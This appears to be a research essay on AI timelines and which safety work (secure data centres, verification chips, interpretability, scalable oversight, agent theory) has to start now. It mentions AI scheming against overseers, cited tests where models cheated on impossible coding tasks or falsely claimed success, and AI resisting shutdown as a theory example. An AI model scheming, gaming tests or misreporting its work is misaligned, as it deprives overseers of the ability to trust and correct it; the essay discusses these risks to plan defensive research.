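How much a planner gains by waiting for better information depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose only one of two approaches to a problem can work, and researchers will know which in two years. The capability is again equally likely to arrive in year 1, 3, 6 or 14.

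- For a five-year project, a team that picks an approach now has a 25% chance of success, since it has even odds of being right and of being in time. A team that waits is sure to be right but has only a 25% chance of being in time, so waiting makes no difference.
- For an eleven-year project, waiting doubles the chance from 12.5% to 25%, because the delay costs nothing.

Two teams could instead start the five-year project now, each using a different approach, and the team with the wrong approach could stop after two years. This gives a 50% chance of success for two extra team-years of work. Chip makers did much the same when they kept developing several kinds of lithography until they had to choose.

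In the example, better information arrives by itself, but often somebody has to do research to get it. Ord noted in the 2014 essay that people might need some early specialist research to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to study. In such cases a planner can start with a small pilot project and postpone the rest.

Ord also listed kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Changing a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training is useful for longer if it comes early in a career. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might well lead to a hundred hours of later work. He also mentioned research with many successive steps, but was unsure how far ahead it had to start, because his examples from business took a couple of years at most. The chip industry's rule of thumb of twelve to fifteen years and the eleven years Webb's mirror took suggest that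 some research has to start much earlier.

In 2014, Ord advised putting more effort into direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He based this on surveys in which the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. The averaged forecast from 2026 has a median in mid-2029. By that date, a field that turned to technical research in 2024 would have had about five years for it.

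### The case for preparing for early arrival

If AI arrives early, only people working now can help make it safe, whereas a later arrival would give many more people time to work on its safety. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this can justify extra work to prepare for early arrival even if late arrival is more likely.

The argument depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra person-year shrinks as more work is done. If nobody knows whether a problem will take ten person-years or 10,000, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from ten person-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra person-year helps about 100 times as much after ten person-years of work as after 1,000.

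Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the five decades after that. He multiplied three ratios, using median estimates from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because its details are easier to foresee.
- The late problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

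The product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable. A second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so both fields grow exponentially. In this model, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt made the two models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

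The estimates varied so widely that the medians mean little by themselves. In the first model, combining all the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining all the highest gives 153. The likelihood of early arrival has also changed a great deal since 2015. If AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, as in the averaged forecast, early arrival is at least 2.3 times as likely as late arrival. With the other estimates unchanged, work on early arrival now comes out ahead in both models, by a factor of about seven in the second. But those other estimates are also eleven years old, and the field has grown since.

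A commenter on Ord's 2014 essay doubts that being early is an advantage in itself. Early researchers do the easiest work and leave harder work for later ones, so the total work done may be the same. This objection is fair if AI arrives late, but if it arrives early, there will be no later researchers to do the easy work.

Another commenter on *Broad timelines*, the forum version of Ord's 2026 essay, gives further reasons to concentrate on early arrival. The commenter thinks the risk is probably higher if AI arrives soon, and that it is easier to plan for a world like the present one. The commenter also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI arrives late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AI arrives early. Ord agrees that society as a whole should prepare more for early arrival, but he thinks specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much and neglect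 projects that take five years or more.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, AI safety groups can build up money, staff and knowledge. If these resources keep growing by 10–25% a year, they will be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Forethought also thinks that a future without an AI takeover will be 30–50% more valuable if full automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because a few people are less likely to seize power.

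On these figures, researchers should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives in 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more in that case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. It thinks funders have more influence if AI arrives later, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year or two. So even people who agree about when AI will arrive may have good reasons to prepare for different dates.

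### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer modelled how a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety would divide it between spending and saving each year to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can pay for research or for influence over AI developers, and savings earn a return. Extra spending in any one year brings diminishing returns, which favours spreading it out. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so progress raises it slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

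The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend in an average year between 2022 and 2030.

| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, so every figure in the table implied that they should spend faster. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is likely to arrive soon, but a reason to save more if it is likely to arrive late, because the funder may need a much larger sum to reach the steep part of the curve.

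Warning time improved the expected outcome by 36% when funders learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend a tenth of their money in that time. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, the improvement was 56%. But an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic would take up more than two-fifths of a six-month warning.

Cook and Corlouer acknowledge several weaknesses in the model. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, some of which got only five minutes' thought. It doesn't properly count research that other people pay for. It treats safety research and AI capabilities as independent, and it assumes that spending can't affect when AGI arrives. If funders could delay AGI by a year, for example by supporting regulation, every safety project would gain a year.

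The model also treats capital as growing smoothly. Cook and Corlouer counted $32 billion as available to the wider effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of their report. Funders who save for a later date also have to allow for the chance that the money won't be there.

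## Which alignment research has to start now

Safety projects vary enormously in how long they take. A building that foreign spies can't penetrate takes years to plan and construct, while Claude found the weakness in HAWK in 60 hours. Models of how fast funders should spend tend to leave out this difference and treat safety research as one good that can be bought in any year.

Four questions help to separate the work that has to start now from the work that can wait:

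- *Does it contain calendar-bound steps?* AI can't shorten these much, so they should start early.
- *Must its steps follow one another?* If so, a million AI researchers may not help much later on.
- *Does it need models that do not yet exist?* If so, researchers can prepare now but can't finish.
- *Can AI do it, with results that people can check?* If so, waiting costs relatively little, as long as somebody has prepared the checks.

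The answers can conflict, and most areas contain several kinds of work. The questions also don't cover how much the work matters or how likely the capability is to arrive around the time the work would finish. That likelihood determines how much harm a delay would do.

Security and verification are two of the most urgent areas, though neither is alignment research in the strict sense. A well-aligned model is less reassuring if a thief can retrain a copy of it, and any plan to slow AI down needs a way to check that governments are complying.

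### Data centres that states cannot break into

A trained model consists mainly of a huge file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer's monitoring. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal such a file. It also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should keep out. Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that level 2 stops opportunistic professionals but not criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 5 should stop the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that prepares companies for level 5. In the talk *Security* (2025), one of its leaders put most leading AI developers between levels 2 and 3.

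The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the requirements that take years to meet. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to a billion dollars, and skills years ahead of anything public. The design cuts the research network off from the outside world and keeps the model weights in smaller enclaves inside that network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. If a model takes up two terabytes and only five gigabytes can leave per day, a thief would need 400 days to copy it.

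Much of this work can't be done quickly. Walls and shielding against stray radio signals belong in a building's original design, and companies can't add them at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop security features, and their customers can influence a chip only while its maker is still designing it. Companies also have to vet their staff far more thoroughly, possibly with the government's help.

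Estimates of the lead time range from about two to five years. Nevo proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, starting with a feasibility study and small pilot centres, followed by full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, another talk, suggests that level 5 could take five years of research and development. The task force wants companies to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In May 2025 its leader hoped to get there in three years or less, so the target may have slipped by more than a year.

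RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that companies could build a level 5 centre today with proven technologies if the centre only runs finished models. The drawbacks are fixed software, few connections and very limited physical access. That may suit a defence ministry, but the task force is most concerned about a company whose AI is close to automating AI research. Such a company constantly trains new models and tries new code, so it could keep a dangerous finished model in RAND's centre but couldn't do its main work there. Using proven technologies also doesn't guarantee that the centre would be finished quickly, as the Webb telescope showed.

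The averaged forecast gives a 47% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive by the end of 2028. Even if companies meet the earlier of the task force's dates, they have only about an even chance of being ready in time, and another year's delay would lower that chance by six or seven percentage points. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

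Choosing sites, designing buildings and negotiating with chip makers therefore can't wait. Anthropic made little progress on physical security in the first phase of its mock high-security environment, which suggests that this work is easy to put off. Nevo also wants better tools for proving that programs meet their specifications, but AI will probably speed this up because a computer can check the proofs.

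### Chips that let others check how they are used

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of dangerous models. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, and neither would want to reveal its code. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that each country had described its known computing truthfully and had no hidden computing. The paper describes six ways to collect the evidence.

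| Method | How it works | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips keep a trustworthy record of what they run | unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | devices read the data that passes between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | meters compare power use with the declared work | unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
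| Whistleblowers | staff report violations | few may come forward |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff | staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | agencies spy on each other | others can't easily verify the findings |

The sensors let inspectors compare a data centre's power use with the jobs it declares. If it draws enough power for 10,000 busy chips but its declared jobs need only 7,000, inspectors can ask what the other 3,000 are doing.

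The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with a small, loyal group of accomplices. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about 20 mechanisms. The ones a treaty needs most, such as meters inside chips and proofs of how a company trained a model, are still in research and development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a workable scheme, but it requires purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

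Waiting also makes the problem larger, because chips sold without these features stay in use. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and all chips sold from the start of 2030 are verifiable. If no chips are retired, half of the stock will be verifiable by the end of that year and seven-eighths by the end of 2032. If the change comes a year later, inspectors will have to deal with twice as many old chips.

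Governments can start with a simpler problem, checking where AI chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes timing how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would help to enforce American export controls now and give inspectors experience for a later treaty.

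*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, gives another reason to hurry. It is much easier for inspectors to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research, so monitoring will get harder as developers create more capable models.

### Interpretability and its 2027 target

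In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that nobody can stop AI progress but people can change the order in which they build things. He wanted interpretability to come sooner. In April 2025, he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*).

FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a longer estimate from Amodei, that it will take five to ten years to reliably understand the inside of a model. The two estimates are compatible if researchers can detect most problems without fully understanding the model.

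By October 2026, Anthropic was regularly using interpretability to assess its models. This is progress, but it falls well short of the target of reliably detecting most problems. Nobody can tell whether a method meets that target without knowing how many problems a model has, and tests with planted problems can give only a partial answer.

Few steps in interpretability research take a fixed amount of time, and AI can run many of the experiments. But the models that matter most don't exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may need a lot of changes to work on them. Counting from 2025, a full understanding would arrive between 2030 and 2035. On the averaged forecast, there is a 60–70% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers will arrive before then. Developers therefore shouldn't count on full understanding arriving in time at the present pace. It seems better to spend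 the next year or two on simpler methods that detect some serious problems, and on tools to apply them quickly to each new model.

### The case for leaving the research to AI

Many researchers expect AI to do most of the remaining work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is perhaps the most careful defence of this plan. It sets the intermediate goal of building AI that does every part of alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. Building this AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without AI's help, they could also build this AI first and use it to speed up the rest.

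Carlsmith's main argument is that people have a poor record of judging conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy. They have a good record with projects that try to raise a number, such as a test score, and with work that resembles ordinary science, in which experiments or mathematics can show that an idea is wrong. Neither kind of check is available when people have to judge conceptual research, so they can only think and argue.

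Much alignment research is now experimental, and its experiments run at the speed of computers. Carlsmith would automate this experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reproduce those results with the AI's help.

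The plan is safe only if people can judge the work well enough and can either prevent the AI from *scheming* (secretly working against them) or check its output so thoroughly that a schemer can't do harm. Developers must also provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith regards a shortage of these as an extremely serious risk and still wants developers to restrain progress in capabilities, so the plan doesn't justify doing nothing until AI can take over the research.

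The most serious objection, from a commenter on the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Capabilities researchers can measure success objectively, for example by revenue, and can try again when they fail. Alignment research depends on fallible human judgement, and a failure might be permanent.

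METR found that the pace of well-specified tasks at Anthropic had doubled, which fits the worry that alignment research is falling behind. The finding doesn't prove that it is, because no comparable measure exists for alignment research.

### Checking work that has no answer key

The plan could fail even if the AI never schemes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear right answers, from fuzzy ones, on which experts can disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks that people consistently misjudge. If developers train an AI on human approval of such work, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss.

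Models already make errors that people can catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

Combining many sound results can also mislead. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten studies test it for scheming. An honest model passes them all, while a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer. Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a schemer passes every study if the assumption is wrong. A model that passes all ten then has about a 9% chance of being a schemer. Anyone who treats the studies as independent will underestimate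 the risk about ninetyfold, even though no single study contains a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several tests that researchers could build now:

- Give an AI the notes and code from a finished research project whose result it hasn't seen, and check whether it reaches the right conclusion.
- Ask it to predict events that depend on one another, to find out whether it combines related evidence correctly.
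- Have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to find them.

Some of these tests need records that are easy to overlook, such as meeting notes and failed drafts. Collecting them takes little effort, but researchers have to do it during the project because the records can't be recreated later. A project also stops being useful as a test once its result enters a model's training data, so developers will need a steady supply of recent or unpublished projects.

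*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways people can supervise AI that knows more than they do, usually with help from other AI. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less knowledgeable person judges. Other methods divide a hard question into easier ones.

Both approaches have gaps. Some of the smaller questions still need expert judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods don't properly combine answers whose errors are related. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could judge new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Human experts might be similarly unable to judge superhuman research.

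Researchers can develop scalable oversight methods now by testing whether they help non-experts reach conclusions that experts already know to be right. They can't run the final test until some AI surpasses the experts too. The work is still urgent because much of the automated research depends on scalable oversight. If the early experiments fail, developers also need to know before they build their plans around these methods.

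### What machine-checked proofs show

The mathematical theory of agents studies how an idealised decision-maker would act, for example when it reasons about copies of itself or about people who may switch it off. Researchers have worked on it for years but have produced little that developers can use, so it seems an obvious area to drop if AI will arrive soon.

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI could take over unfinished research. His argument applies especially to theory that would take people decades, because such theory can be useful soon only if AI finishes it. Interpretability can be useful within a few years, so people have reason to do it even if AI never continues the work.

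The results of 2026 strengthen part of this argument. AI systems proved major theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and some of the proofs passed a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. People can therefore know that these theorems hold without trusting the AI or following its reasoning. Theoretical work checked this way can evidently go much faster than planners used to assume, so there is less reason to spend years proving things by hand.

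But a proof checker can't show that a theorem uses the right definitions. Suppose theorists want to prove that a certain kind of AI will never resist shutdown. They define the AI as a program that maximises a score, and resistance as blocking the off switch. Even if an AI system proves the theorem and the checker accepts it, the result may be useless, because a real model might not maximise any such score. It might also persuade its operators not to use the switch, which the definition of resistance leaves out.

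Fast proofs can help people choose better definitions, because an AI can show within hours that a definition leads to absurd results. But proofs only expose definitions that are mathematically bad. Finding out whether a good definition describes real AI systems takes experiments and judgement. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's relativity as conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could test its predictions. A theory of agents might also become testable, and work on it would then be much safer to automate.

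The successes in mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how well AI can do conceptual work that lacks such a check. AI may turn out to be good at it, and Carlsmith already finds current models useful for philosophy. But people may be unable to tell good work from persuasive work, and better theorem provers don't solve that problem.

The replies to Nesov raise more practical objections. One commenter accepts that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thinks short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from more immediate work. The commenter also warns that a flawed theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work still matters.

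Others ask who would use AI to continue the work. One thinks that research without the support of AI companies' leaders will be ignored. Another replies that anyone can use the models the companies sell. A third answers that the companies may keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI can do research. Faster AI progress makes this problem worse, because a public model 90 days behind the best one may then be far less capable.

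These objections justify keeping the effort small, but not stopping it. A few people can define the main terms, explain why they matter and list the results that would show a definition is wrong. Proving theorems can mostly wait. Engineering projects whose results are easy to check can also wait, as another reply suggests, because AI will make engineering cheaper.

### People and institutions take time too

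In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to future AI, such as the search for new drugs that AI will soon find faster than people could by hand. Their main exceptions are problems that arise and opportunities that disappear before AI can help.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. But once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. Negotiating treaties and building institutions also takes years, and leaders may not learn fast enough when change is rapid.

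A commenter objects that the paper assumes people can align superintelligence, which nobody has established. The objection matters for anything left to aligned AI, but it doesn't weaken the case for acting early on the rest and, if anything, is a reason to leave less for later.

Training researchers may also take too long. A doctorate commonly takes four to six years, and the averaged forecast gives a 60% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers arrives by the end of 2030. Shorter routes, such as apprenticeships and moving experienced engineers into safety work, are more likely to produce researchers in time. According to the talk on model weights, its field grew from two part-time people to a few dozen in two years.

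Alignment research will still need these people as AI improves. The field is young, and Carlsmith points out that it has few experts who can give feedback on an AI's work. Companies may also go through a period when they want experienced people to supervise large numbers of AIs doing research, and nobody can train those people in a month.

### Can any of it be ready in time?

Some people think that no research will be ready unless governments slow AI down. One person replied to Nesov that safety research is already far behind, that it couldn't keep up even from an equal start, and that the AI that is supposed to help can't be trusted. The averaged forecast gives this view some support, since even a one-year project has a 30% chance of being late if it starts at the end of 2026, and most projects take longer. Developers may not get a second attempt if they wrongly conclude that a very capable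 model is safe.

This is a strong argument for slowing down, but it doesn't make early research pointless. An international slowdown would need ways to verify compliance, which also take time to develop. Research can also show that present methods are failing, which might persuade governments to act. If governments did gain ten years, they would still need people who knew how to use the time. Carlsmith wants more restraint too, but thinks it unwise to count on a long global pause.

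A slowdown would make longer projects more worthwhile, especially full interpretability, doctoral training and theory. It would change much less about what has to start first, because buildings, chips and treaties take years either way.

| Verdict | Area | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | Sites, buildings and staff vetting for secure data centres | construction and vetting take years | a way to secure existing centres within months |
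| Start now | Chips that support verification | design takes years, and unverifiable chips pile up | reliable devices that work with any existing chip |
| Start now | Tests of AI work that is hard to check | nobody can recreate lost records, and automated research needs the tests | evidence that skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest |
| Start now | Scalable oversight | much later research depends on it | failure in tests with known answers, which would strengthen the case for slowing AI |
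| Start now, on a small scale | Definitions for a theory of agents | the work is serial and has no reliable check | predictions that experiments on real models can test |
| Start now | Training researchers | people need years of experience | very early arrival, which favours hiring people who already have it |
| Prepare now and do later | Interpretability of the most capable models | the models don't exist yet | methods that transfer to new models without much change |
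| Prepare now and do later | Final tests of oversight | they need AI that surpasses human experts | a convincing substitute for such AI |
| Can wait | Proofs from agreed definitions | AI works fast and a computer can check the result | a theorem that would decide which other work to start |
| Can wait | Proving that security software is correct | AI will probably make it much faster | signs that attackers are gaining more from AI than defenders |
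| Can wait | Engineering projects with clear measures of success | AI will make them cheaper | a result that developers need for a decision this year |
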